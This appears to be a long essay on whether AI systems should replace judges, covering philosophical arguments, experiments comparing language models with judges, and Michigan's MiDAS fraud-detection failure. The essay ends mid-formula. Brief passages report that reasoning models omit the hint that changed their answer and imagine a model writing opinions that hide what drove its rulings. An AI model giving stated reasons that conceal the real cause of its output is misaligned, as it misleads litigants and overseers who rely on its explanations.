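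The weak point is the claim that the monster can only predict. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes this in the thought experiment and then extends it to all data-driven AI. But the Martian could also describe a human judge's thoughts as movements of particles, and they would still be thoughts about the law. A physical or statistical description of a process does not rule out reasoning.

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the question more pressing. The program that sorted huskies from wolves went from picture to label with no step in which it could state a reason. A reasoning model can write that a statute contains an exception, and that sentence becomes part of the input for the rest of its answer. A stated legal reason can therefore help cause the ruling, which weakens the charge that such a system merely matches patterns.

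The stated reasons may still be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. The experiment shows that a long and sensible chain of reasoning can omit the factor that changed the answer, though both models are now old and newer ones may behave differently.

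Cox also cites work by Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) on evaluating moral competence in language models, which is difficult because a model's text can mimic competent moral reasoning. This evidence supports Tasioulas's more modest worry that we can't assume the reasons in an opinion produced the result, but it doesn't prove Ebrahimi Afrouzi's claim that machines can never have the right rationale. Researchers can measure how often the stated reasons didn't produce the result, and developers may be able to make this less common.

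### Judge Mann's coin

The demand that judges give their true reasons favours human judges only if they do so. The coin-tossing judge described earlier doesn't, and Cox sets out this judge's dilemma in an imaginary case called *Primo v. Turner*.

An empty driverless car is speeding towards a junction where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, can hack the car, but only to make it swerve right, where Primo is cycling. She does so, and the car hits Primo, but the students survive. Primo sues for battery, and Turner argues public necessity, the legal defence for people who cause harm to prevent a public disaster.

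Judge Hugh Mann is torn between two theories of what a judge should do in this case. Under the first, necessity is no defence against paying damages when the defendant used somebody as a mere means of saving others, so Primo should win. Under the second, the judge should follow established law, which makes public necessity a complete defence, so Turner should win. Mann thinks each theory is 50% likely to be right. Under either theory, the answer is obvious and ruling the other way would be a serious wrong. He tosses a coin, Turner wins the toss, and Mann must then decide whether to mention the coin in his opinion.

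| Mann's ruling | If the theory favouring Primo is right | If the theory favouring Turner is right |
|---|---|---|
| Primo wins | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Turner wins | Right result missed, obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, and the opinion admits that the coin decided | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

Mann doesn't mention the coin because admitting to it is the only option he knows to be wrong. He would also have to keep quiet if he broke the tie by asking which party could more easily bear the cost. One theory would condemn him for letting people use Primo's body because Primo has good insurance, and the other would condemn him for distorting a plain legal rule.

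Cox finds a related problem in easy cases. If every theory a judge takes seriously gives the same answer, her opinion doesn't reveal which theory she holds or how she will decide when the theories conflict.

Tasioulas can excuse judges who hide their prejudices by saying that they fall short of an ideal, but that excuse is harder to apply to Mann, who is conscientious and rational and still publishes an incomplete explanation. Even so, Mann's explanation is much better than the husky program's. He sincerely regarded the legal argument for Turner as strong, and he would not have considered that ruling without it. The coin only chose between two rulings that he had serious legal reasons to consider. A machine could do equally well if legal reasoning narrowed its options and chance decided among those that remained.

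### Standing behind a ruling

Tasioulas has a stronger argument based on answerability. A judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to each ruling as the one it requires. Others can hold her to these commitments because she could have refused any of them. Tasioulas thinks a machine cannot commit itself to anything, because it cannot consider whether it should serve the legal system at all. Even a program with transparent rules, whose legal reasons really produced its ruling, would lack this capacity.

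He thinks answerability is valuable regardless of the result. A litigant who expects to lose may still want a hearing, and one who thinks the judge was badly wrong may still value that somebody considered the law and took responsibility. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reported that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. Neither preference settles the matter, but the offenders' view is not simply a mistake about accuracy.

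Defenders of AI judges can reply that the people who designed the system and put it into the courts remain responsible. Tasioulas accepts this, but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. A judge who refused the asylum seeker would have to defend that refusal. If a program refused her and she asked its chief designer why, he could explain how the system works and defend its overall error rate, but he would give every other applicant the same answer. He may never have heard of her, and if he read her file he might think the ruling was wrong.

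As a compromise, a human judge could read the machine's draft and issue it only if she agreed with it. She would then make the decision, and most of the machine's accuracy might be preserved. But she would add an error each time she overruled a correct draft, and if she never overruled a draft, it would be hard to believe that she was making up her own mind. Making a human answerable in this way reduces accuracy or takes more time, and usually does both.

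### Reciprocity between judge and judged

Tasioulas uses "reciprocity" to mean that judge and litigant exercise the same capacity on the same law. A shopkeeper works out what the law requires and runs her business accordingly. If somebody sues her, the judge works out what the law required of her, and the law binds the judge as it bound her. At the trial she argues that she complied, and the judge's reasons can show her that he understood her argument, even if he rejects it. Juries extend this relationship to ordinary citizens.

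A program might well respond to her arguments more thoroughly than a busy judge would. But on Tasioulas's view, she could not get a reply from someone who also has to decide whether to be guided by the law. How much this matters will vary from person to person, and some litigants would surely prefer the more thorough reply.

Tasioulas identifies reciprocity at two levels, between human beings and between members of the same political community. An asylum seeker is not yet a member of the community whose law decides her case, so she can claim only reciprocity between human beings. The argument from shared citizenship is therefore weaker in asylum cases than in criminal trials, although the stakes may be just as high.

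Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he compares real machines with idealised judges. Many judges explain their decisions badly, and institutions often make it hard to hold them accountable. He replies that human judging is valuable partly because it *could* live up to these ideals, which gives people a hope that no machine can offer. That hope is little comfort to someone like Kenney, who lost his appeal before a single member of the Board of Immigration Appeals. Tasioulas also grants that reciprocity may be worth little or nothing where rulings systematically depart from the law or the law itself is grossly unjust.

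He gives no overall verdict, because whether to use an AI judge depends on the area of law, the values at stake and the resources available. AI might reasonably replace human judges in some courts and only assist them in others. Resources could matter a lot. Tasioulas cites research by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. Courts in India have a backlog of 30 million cases, and courts in Brazil have one of 100 million. If people's cases are never heard, they don't get reciprocity from human judges either.

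### Who decides what counts as better?

The same uncertainty is a problem for the better-decision argument, because whoever builds the machine may be as unsure as Judge Mann. Cox gives two examples of what goes wrong if the builder simply picks the most plausible theory of good judging.

In one example, the builder thinks there is a 51% chance that theory 1 is right and a 49% chance that theory 2 is. Theory 1 allows a ruling for either side, while theory 2 allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. The plaintiff should win, because that ruling is acceptable whichever theory is right. But a machine that follows theory 1 alone might rule for the defendant and take a needless 49% risk of error.

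In the other, the builder is 90% confident in theory 1 and 10% confident in theory 2. Under theory 1, the defendant should win, but a ruling for the plaintiff would be only a minor mistake. Under theory 2, the plaintiff should win, and a ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. Suppose a minor mistake has a seriousness of 1 and a huge one has a seriousness of 20. The expected seriousness of error is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for a ruling for the defendant and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for a ruling for the plaintiff. The plaintiff should therefore win, even though the builder is fairly sure that the defendant has the better case. Cox warns that real theories of judging may have no common scale of seriousness, so this calculation will often be impossible.

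The experts on Volokh's panel may hold several theories, so his machine doesn't follow a single one. But counting how many of them an opinion persuades brings back the same problem, because the count doesn't reflect how much is at stake for the person who might be wronged. If nine experts mildly favour the defendant and the tenth thinks that ruling would be a disaster, the defendant still wins by nine to one.

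A better machine could take its own uncertainty into account. Cox notes that computer scientists are already working on systems that treat their goals as uncertain, act cautiously and ask people questions. She therefore thinks we should ask how much to settle in advance. A driver can sensibly resolve never to swerve for squirrels, because there is no time to deliberate on the road. A court may do better to decide one case at a time, because a new case can show that a principle everyone accepted was mistaken. A machine that worked like this might suit a court, but it would keep consulting humans, so it would be less independent than the judge Volokh has in mind.

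### What would make a judge flawless?

Volokh requires only that an AI judge perform as well as an average human judge. The hardest test of the case for human judges is a machine that makes no mistakes, and "no mistakes" could mean at least three things.

Accuracy in an AI judge could mean that every ruling is *correct in law*. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Jack Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new democracy in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. It can also tell people in advance how it would rule. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome such machines. Such machines would also serve one of the aims Tasioulas gives the rule of law, because people could find out exactly how the law applied to them before acting. Where the law permits several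 outcomes, such as a range of prison sentences, a legally flawless judge would stay within the range and treat like cases alike.

A judge who was flawless in this sense could still do terrible things. If a statute barred every asylum seeker who applied a day late, Judge.AI would correctly refuse a woman who had spent the last week before the deadline in a coma. A judge whose rulings were *correct in morals* would avoid this through equity or mercy. Not everyone wants that from a court; Kant called equity a "mute divinity" to which courts should not listen. People who relied on a morally flawless judge would also have to consider whether it is enough to defer to a verdict they do not understand.

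Finally, a flawless judge could be one whose rulings are *known to be correct*. This is much harder to achieve than correctness itself, and Volokh's test could not establish it. Suppose each test case has two possible results and the experts' settled view is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A flawless program would persuade them in 90 cases, while a program that shared all their mistakes would persuade them in all 100 and win. The flawless program might talk the experts out of some of their mistakes, but to them this would feel the same as being talked into new ones.

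Cases with known answers are a better test, but they give limited assurance. A program that decided 300 such cases correctly could still have an error rate of about 1%, because a program with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An error rate of 1% would mean about 100 wrong rulings among 10,000 applicants. The estimate also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. Tasioulas adds that people who stop deciding cases may lose the skill they need to check the machine's work.

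If an AI judge were flawless in both law and morals, appeals would have nothing to correct. Answerability, reciprocity and recognition would then have to justify replacing a right answer with a possibly wrong one, which is hard to do when the wrong answer could send the asylum seeker back to torture.

In practice, nobody would know that the AI judge was flawless, and appeals are one of the main ways to find its mistakes. A state that abolished appeals because the AI judge had no known mistakes would lose much of its chance of discovering one.

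## Language models and human judges given the same cases

Volokh's contest would need a panel of experts to grade the opinions. A simpler test is to give a language model a case that real judges decided in an experiment and compare the rulings. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Shivam Saran have done this twice, first with a war-crimes appeal in *Judge AI* (2026) and then with a dispute over a car crash.

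### The war-crimes appeal

The human rulings in the first study come from an earlier experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a former head of the Yugoslav army. Perišić had supported a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes, but its appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes. The judges in the experiment had to decide whether the offence requires specific direction.

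Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction is unnecessary, which favours upholding the conviction, and the other half received a ruling that it is necessary, which favours reversal. Neither precedent was binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The trial judgments against the two men were nearly identical.

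The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The researchers later gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character (Spamann and Klöhn, 2023, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*).

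Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. GPT-4o was OpenAI's most advanced model when they began. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it summarized the judgment and the precedent and worked from those summaries. The rates below follow from the counts and differences in their paper, which uses a corrected version of the judges' data.

| Share upholding the conviction | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
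|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat, precedent favours conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Vuković, precedent favours conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Horvat, precedent favours reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Vuković, precedent favours reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Across both precedents, the judges upheld 56% of Horvat's convictions and 93% of Vuković's. The model's rates were 90% and 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The precedent did affect the model, which upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent favoured conviction and 76% when it favoured reversal.

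Legal scholars call the model's style *formalism*, which means deciding by legal rules alone, whatever the consequences. The judges behaved more as predicted by *legal realism*, the view that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences, and sometimes set the law aside when it leads to a result they think wrong.

GPT-4o was not a very strict formalist, though. It still upheld the conviction in 38 of the 50 runs in which precedent supported overturning it, so the students followed precedent more closely than it did. Posner and Saran suspect that it leaned towards upholding convictions because appeal courts usually uphold them. When they repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 rulings changed. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model with some randomness in its output can have occasion noise.

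The written reasons were formalist in all three groups, at least about the defendant, and nobody mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its opinions, and the judges did so in 61% of theirs. Three judges, about a tenth of the group, wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in this way, but unlike the judges, it was not under time pressure.

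### Telling the model to be less formal

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges by telling it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. The model's answers frequently mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but called it irrelevant to his guilt. His character still had no significant effect on the rulings, but the effect of precedent disappeared. The average gap between the model and the judges shrank slightly, but only because the model followed the law less closely.

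Asking GPT-4o to adopt a judicial philosophy didn't change its decision either. It could predict that some fictional judges with different philosophies would free Horvat, but when Posner and Saran told it to decide as a legal realist itself, it upheld his conviction every time and used policy arguments to explain why the law was right.

The defendant's character did affect the model's answers under one prompt, in which Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The model was more likely to agree with the conviction of Horvat, the remorseful defendant, than with that of the other defendant, whereas the judges were harsher on the other.

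Of 14 further tests that ran the original task on newer models with various settings, 12 produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some models responded to the defendant's character, though not always in the same direction. Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents, followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy.

### The car crash

American judges rarely hear war-crimes appeals, so the second study used an ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. A passenger suffers severe injuries while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

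Which state's law applied depended on where the judge sat. A judge in Wyoming had to follow a *rule*, to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota had to follow a *standard*, a looser instruction to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived at the time of the crash. They varied the locations so that each state's law was sometimes correct, and made either the passenger or the driver more likeable, for example by making a character a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

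In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials 200 times. It gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more likeable party.

| Court and correct answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, cap applies | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
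| South Dakota, cap applies | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 got half the cases right because it always applied the law of the friends' home state, which was correct in South Dakota but not in Wyoming.

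All of these models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, have now been superseded, so the low scores of the older ones are little guide to what a court could use today. GPT-5's perfect score is also limited evidence, because its 200 runs cover eight variations of a single case and are more like one person answering 200 times than like 200 judges. Posner and Saran checked whether the model had memorised the experiment by asking it where the materials came from. It could not name the study and several times credited Cass Sunstein.

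### How many of the judges were wrong?

The 52% figure depends mostly on South Dakota, where 48 of the 61 judges sat. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard there has only one correct answer. Judges applying it must consider several connections, including where the injury happened, and the legal materials in the file allow exceptions for various reasons. One judge may have used discretion reasonably in choosing Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas.

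Discretion doesn't excuse getting the facts or the legal test wrong, so counting every South Dakota ruling as permissible is too generous to the judges. That approach leaves only the 13 Wyoming judges, three of whom departed from the rule, two by openly relying on a public policy exception to avoid the cap. The law looks at where people lived when the accident happened, and the driver moved to another state afterward. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings that came out "wrong", the judge relied on that move and wrote that the friends lived in different states. At least 14 of the 61 judges, or 23%, made a plain legal mistake, and GPT-5 made none.

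This supports the first reading of both studies, that the judges erred and the machine did better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who normally have clerks, colleagues and more than 50 minutes. Still, many real judges are hurried too, and an immigration judge with a full docket might have less than 50 minutes for a case.

### Equity and mercy

On the second reading, the judges departed from the rules because they saw what was at stake for the people involved. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that good judges should sometimes do this, because laws have to be general and some cases don't fit any general statement. The lawmaker provides for the usual case. When an exception arises, equity requires the judge to decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known of it. Aristotle compared this to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the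 stone.

Suppose a statute meant to stop fraud denies asylum to anyone who enters on false papers. One applicant used false papers because her government refuses to issue real ones to her minority group. A judge who makes an exception for her is exercising equity, because the rule was not meant for people in her position. If the court applies the rule to her anyway, she can complain of injustice.

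Mercy, unlike equity, doesn't require a defect in the rule. A man who deserves his sentence for fraud might ask for a shorter one because he is dying. The judge has a compassionate reason to agree, but the full sentence would not be unjust. Kant, who wanted courts to ignore equity, thought that pardoning offenders was the highest injustice, with narrow exceptions. Tasioulas replies that the law itself can contain mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a reason for leniency.

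The danger is that equity varies with the judge. In England, people who could not get justice from the ordinary courts petitioned the Lord Chancellor, who decided by conscience. The seventeenth-century jurist John Selden complained that this was like making the Chancellor's foot the standard measure of length, since one Chancellor has a long foot and another a short one. Selden was complaining about noise, as critics of the Miami asylum rulings do now. Later Chancellors turned equity into rules and precedents, which made it more predictable and less like Aristotle's flexible lead ruler.

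Tasioulas thinks Sunstein and his co-authors are wrong to treat discretion as noisy in itself. Whether a departure from a rule is noise depends on whether there was a good reason to depart in that case and whether judges reliably respond to such reasons. Two judges who treat similar-looking applicants differently may both be right if one applicant had papers available to her and the other did not.

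### Were the judges exercising equity?

In the war-crimes case, the judges fail the first part of Tasioulas's test. The legal question on appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction, and Horvat's regret after the war has no bearing on that. His regret could support a lighter sentence as an act of mercy, but the American judges were deciding whether to uphold his conviction. Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as a sign that Horvat lacked a guilty mind at the time, but no judge wrote this. The two defendants also differed in nationality, so some of the apparent compassion for a remorseful man could have been prejudice against the Serb defendant.

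A defender of the judges can say that the precedents were not binding and the legal question was close, so the judges, like Cox's Judge Mann, had to break the tie somehow, and Horvat's character is at least more relevant than a coin toss. That may be true, but Vuković cannot challenge a tie-breaker on appeal if no judge mentions it in their reasons.

The judges' response was also inconsistent. When the precedent favoured conviction, they were 60 percentage points more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's. When it favoured reversal, the gap was only 5 points. Horvat did much worse when the law was on his side, which is when judges looking for a lawful way to spare him should have found one. Chance may explain this, since each version of the case had only about eight judges, but in that case the sample is also too small to show much wisdom in their decisions.

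*Judges in the Lab* extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, who also chose a prison sentence. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant attributes or of "sentence anchors", figures that can pull a judge's choice towards them. Equity might explain why judges respond to a person's character, but it can't explain why they respond to an arbitrary number.

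The car crash case is the best evidence for the second reading. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, though the law as Klerman and Spamann understood it required 46% to apply it. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were averse to caps because it seemed unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages. Many judges share this view in real life, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages. The view applies to any victim, likeable or not, which fits the lack of a sympathy effect.

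But nine South Dakota judges made the opposite departure, imposing a cap when the friends' home state had none. Aversion to caps cannot explain those rulings, and confusion about where the friends lived explains at least five of them. The overall pattern was also not statistically significant. Even a judge who disliked the cap was probably not exercising equity in Aristotle's sense. A legislature that caps damages for pain and suffering has not overlooked people with severe injuries, since they are the ones the cap affects. A judge who refuses to apply the cap is disagreeing with the legislature, which may sometimes be right but needs a defence other than equity.

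Judges rarely offer that defence. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski 2015) points out that their oaths require them to put aside their feelings about litigants. When a senator asked Elena Kagan whether the heart decides the hardest cases, she answered that "it's law all the way down", according to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The two Wyoming judges who invoked public policy are the exception. They departed from the rule and gave a reason, which the losing side could read and a higher court could reject. Giving such a reason comes much closer to supporting the argument for human judges than anything in the war-crimes rulings does.

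### Whose decisions were better?

Posner and Saran say in *Judge AI* that we do not know, and may be unable to know, whether the models or the human judges made better decisions, because there is no objective standard to measure them against. The experiments can show how closely a decision followed a rule, but not whether it should have. If human judges' departures from the rules help the law develop and keep the public's trust, a machine that always follows the rules could damage the rule of law.

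Another reason they lean against the machine is that GPT-4o ruled like the law students, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than experienced professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be better at applying a precedent to a file, which is close to what they do in exams, and worse at nearly everything else a judge does. Judges could pick up bad habits from experience along with good ones. The comparison with students also doesn't account for the 14 judges who misapplied the test for where the friends lived.

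Where the law gives a clear and fair answer, GPT-5's record is a strong reason to prefer the machine. But where the rule produces an unfair result, as it does for the applicant with no papers, following it perfectly leads to that result. Neither experiment included a case of that kind, so neither tested whether judges or models would detect the unfairness.

### Could a machine exercise equity?

The simplest proposal is to instruct a model to weigh hardship. This can go wrong, as it did when GPT-4o received the instruction about sympathy and followed precedent less without becoming more responsive to the defendant. GPT-4o is an old model, and the instruction was poor because sympathy was not a good reason in that case. A current model with a better instruction might do well. But "weigh hardship" is still a rule, and a model could apply it mechanically by reducing the penalty whenever a file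 mentions a sick child.

A model trained on judges' published opinions would have few examples of departures from the law to learn from, because the opinions seldom admit to them. It could instead learn to match the judges' results, including the influence of a defendant's character, and to write opinions that never mention that influence. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

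Some models already depart from rules without being told to. In the South Dakota version of the car crash, GPT-4o wrongly avoided the cap in 21 runs, and in seven of them it mentioned the lack of a cap in Nebraska as part of its reasoning. One opinion appealed to compensating the victim. None of the 17 judges who made the same ruling mentioned the cap, so the model's opinions disclosed more on this point, although more than half of its wrong opinions also contained the mistake about where the friends lived.

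Researchers could get better evidence by applying Tasioulas's test to pairs of cases that differ in one respect. In one case, the applicant used false papers because her government would not give her real ones. In the other, she had a valid passport and used false papers to hide a criminal record. A model exercising equity should make an exception for the first applicant but not the second. It should keep doing so when the researchers change her name, her nationality or how well she writes, and it should recognise kinds of exceptions that its instructions don't list. Judges should take the same test, since the experiments so far give little reason to assume they would pass.

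Even if a model passed the test, Ebrahimi Afrouzi would still ask whether it had the right rationale, and others would ask whether it understood why the rule was unjust. Passing would also create a problem of authority. When one judge makes an exception, it affects one person and a higher court can reverse it. If every court used the same model, its exception would apply at once to everyone in the same position. That would treat like cases alike, but it would come close to amending the statute.

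A court could avoid this by letting the model decide routine cases and leaving exceptions to a human. Posner and Saran suggest something similar for low-stakes disputes that call for a mechanical application of rules, with human judges reviewing the results. But somebody has to notice the exception first, and a model that treats the applicant's lack of papers as legally irrelevant would not flag her case for a human.

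## Michigan's MiDAS system: what an appeal can and cannot correct

When neither the machine nor an official catches an error, the person affected has to object. How much objecting helps depends on whether people learn of the decision in time and who hears their objections. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, MiDAS, decide which claimants had committed fraud. Most of its accusations were false, and although the accused had a right to appeal, appeals corrected at most a tenth of the false accusations.

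### How the system found fraud

Michigan needed money when its Unemployment Insurance Agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3% in the recession after the 2008 crisis, and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's Auditor General had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years.

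The consulting firm CSG told Michigan's unemployment agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the punishment seemed too harsh. CSG also wanted an examiner to review the computer's recommendations, but the agency chose to let MiDAS decide many cases alone.

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed logic trees, which are fixed chains of questions, written by the agency. A case usually began when MiDAS found a discrepancy between what a claimant and an employer had reported. The claimants alleged that it didn't check whether the employer had made a mistake, according to a 2019 appeal ruling available on vLex.

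The same ruling describes "income spreading", in which MiDAS averaged a person's earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose a cook earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight weeks. MiDAS would record earnings of $500 for every week and treat the eight truthful reports as lies.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who corresponded online had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the logic trees required a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. The form didn't warn them of this. Some of the multiple-choice options also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose. Intent separates fraud from a mistake, and MiDAS had no means of assessing it.

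The agency then sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant. The other accused her of misleading the agency, without explaining why it thought she had done so intentionally. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman who had lost a cleaning job and was eligible for her benefits, but received a letter demanding more than $13,000.

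If the claimant did not object within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If she did not pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

### How many findings were false?

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings from this period that claimants had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The computer had started another 22,589 and then referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In total, there were about 44,000 false findings.

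The 93% error rate given in many accounts comes from an earlier review, which the Associated Press (2017) says became public in December 2016. The review covered 22,427 purely automated cases, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. If the later 40,195 cases include these, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the other 17,768, for an overall rate of 85%.

"False" means that the fraud finding was reversed. The agency says that in most reversals, the claimant had received benefits she was not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So many of these people still owed something, but not a penalty for fraud. The 85% is a share of accusations, so it leaves out the claimants whom MiDAS rightly left alone and any fraud it missed.

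Huq's essay for Psyche compares the 85% with the 44% and says the humans were not much better than a coin toss. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the cases were not assigned at random and staff used the same logic trees as the computer, which required them to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. An official who must follow such a rule is hardly judging the individual case. The 44% is a fair measure of what happened when Michigan added staff to MiDAS, but it is little guide to what an examiner who was free to ask about intent would have done.

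### Objecting to MiDAS

Claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, appeal to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, go to an appellate commission and finally take the case to a state court. But the 30-day deadline for starting this process often passed before they knew they had been accused. The agency did not tell them in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

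Teddy Broe missed his deadline because the agency had written to an online account he no longer used, as he had stopped claiming benefits. Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022) quotes a radio interview in which David Vela said his notice went to the wrong address. The state eventually claimed more than $25,000 from him, and he worked twelve-hour days when it began taking his wages. Some claimants were partly at fault. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency and leaving its letters unread.

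When Michigan's unemployment agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014, he protested online and on time. The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. The agency examined what he had submitted only later, and concluded that he had been eligible all along. According to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog of appeals exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015.

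Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total. Even if every one of those appeals overturned a false finding, they corrected only about 10% of the false findings. The other 44,000 or so stood until the agency reviewed them.

Too few people in Michigan appealed, but those who did usually had good reason to. The state auditor found that judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If that rate held for all appeals, about 92% of the people who appealed had been wrongly accused, compared with about 70% of those who did not.

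### The lawsuits

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A federal settlement approved in January 2017 required it to stop collecting money unless its staff reviewed the case individually, confirmed the finding and sent a new notice. In August 2017, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million as a result of its reviews. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

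Bauserman sued for damages in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled in 2017 that he had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived the case in 2019, holding that the time limit ran from when the state first took someone's property. The Supreme Court then decided by four votes to three, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), that people could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process, even though the agency had already returned Bauserman's money. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim.

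Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval on January 29, 2024, and payments were due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people were to share the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The settlement excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before March 9, 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Those people could get refunds but no share of the damages, regardless of how much the accusation had harmed them.

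The federal case against officials and contractors went less well for claimants. A trial judge refused to let Cahoo and the others sue as a class. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit then granted immunity to the last two agency supervisors in the case, without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and could have appealed before the state took anything, so no earlier ruling had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful. The right to appeal thus helped protect the supervisors, even though appeals had corrected few errors. Claims against two contractors were still pending when the court ruled.

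### What is an appeal worth?

The earlier count of errors left after appeals took no account of how many people appeal, so *c* and *w* now stand for what happens in a single appeal. Let *e* be the share of first decisions that are wrong. A share *p* of the wrongly decided people appeal, and each of their appeals has a chance *c* of correcting the error. Among people who received the right decision, a share *q* appeal anyway, and each of their appeals has a chance *w* of producing a wrong ruling. This gives

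final error = *e*(1 − *pc*) + (1 − *e*)*qw*.

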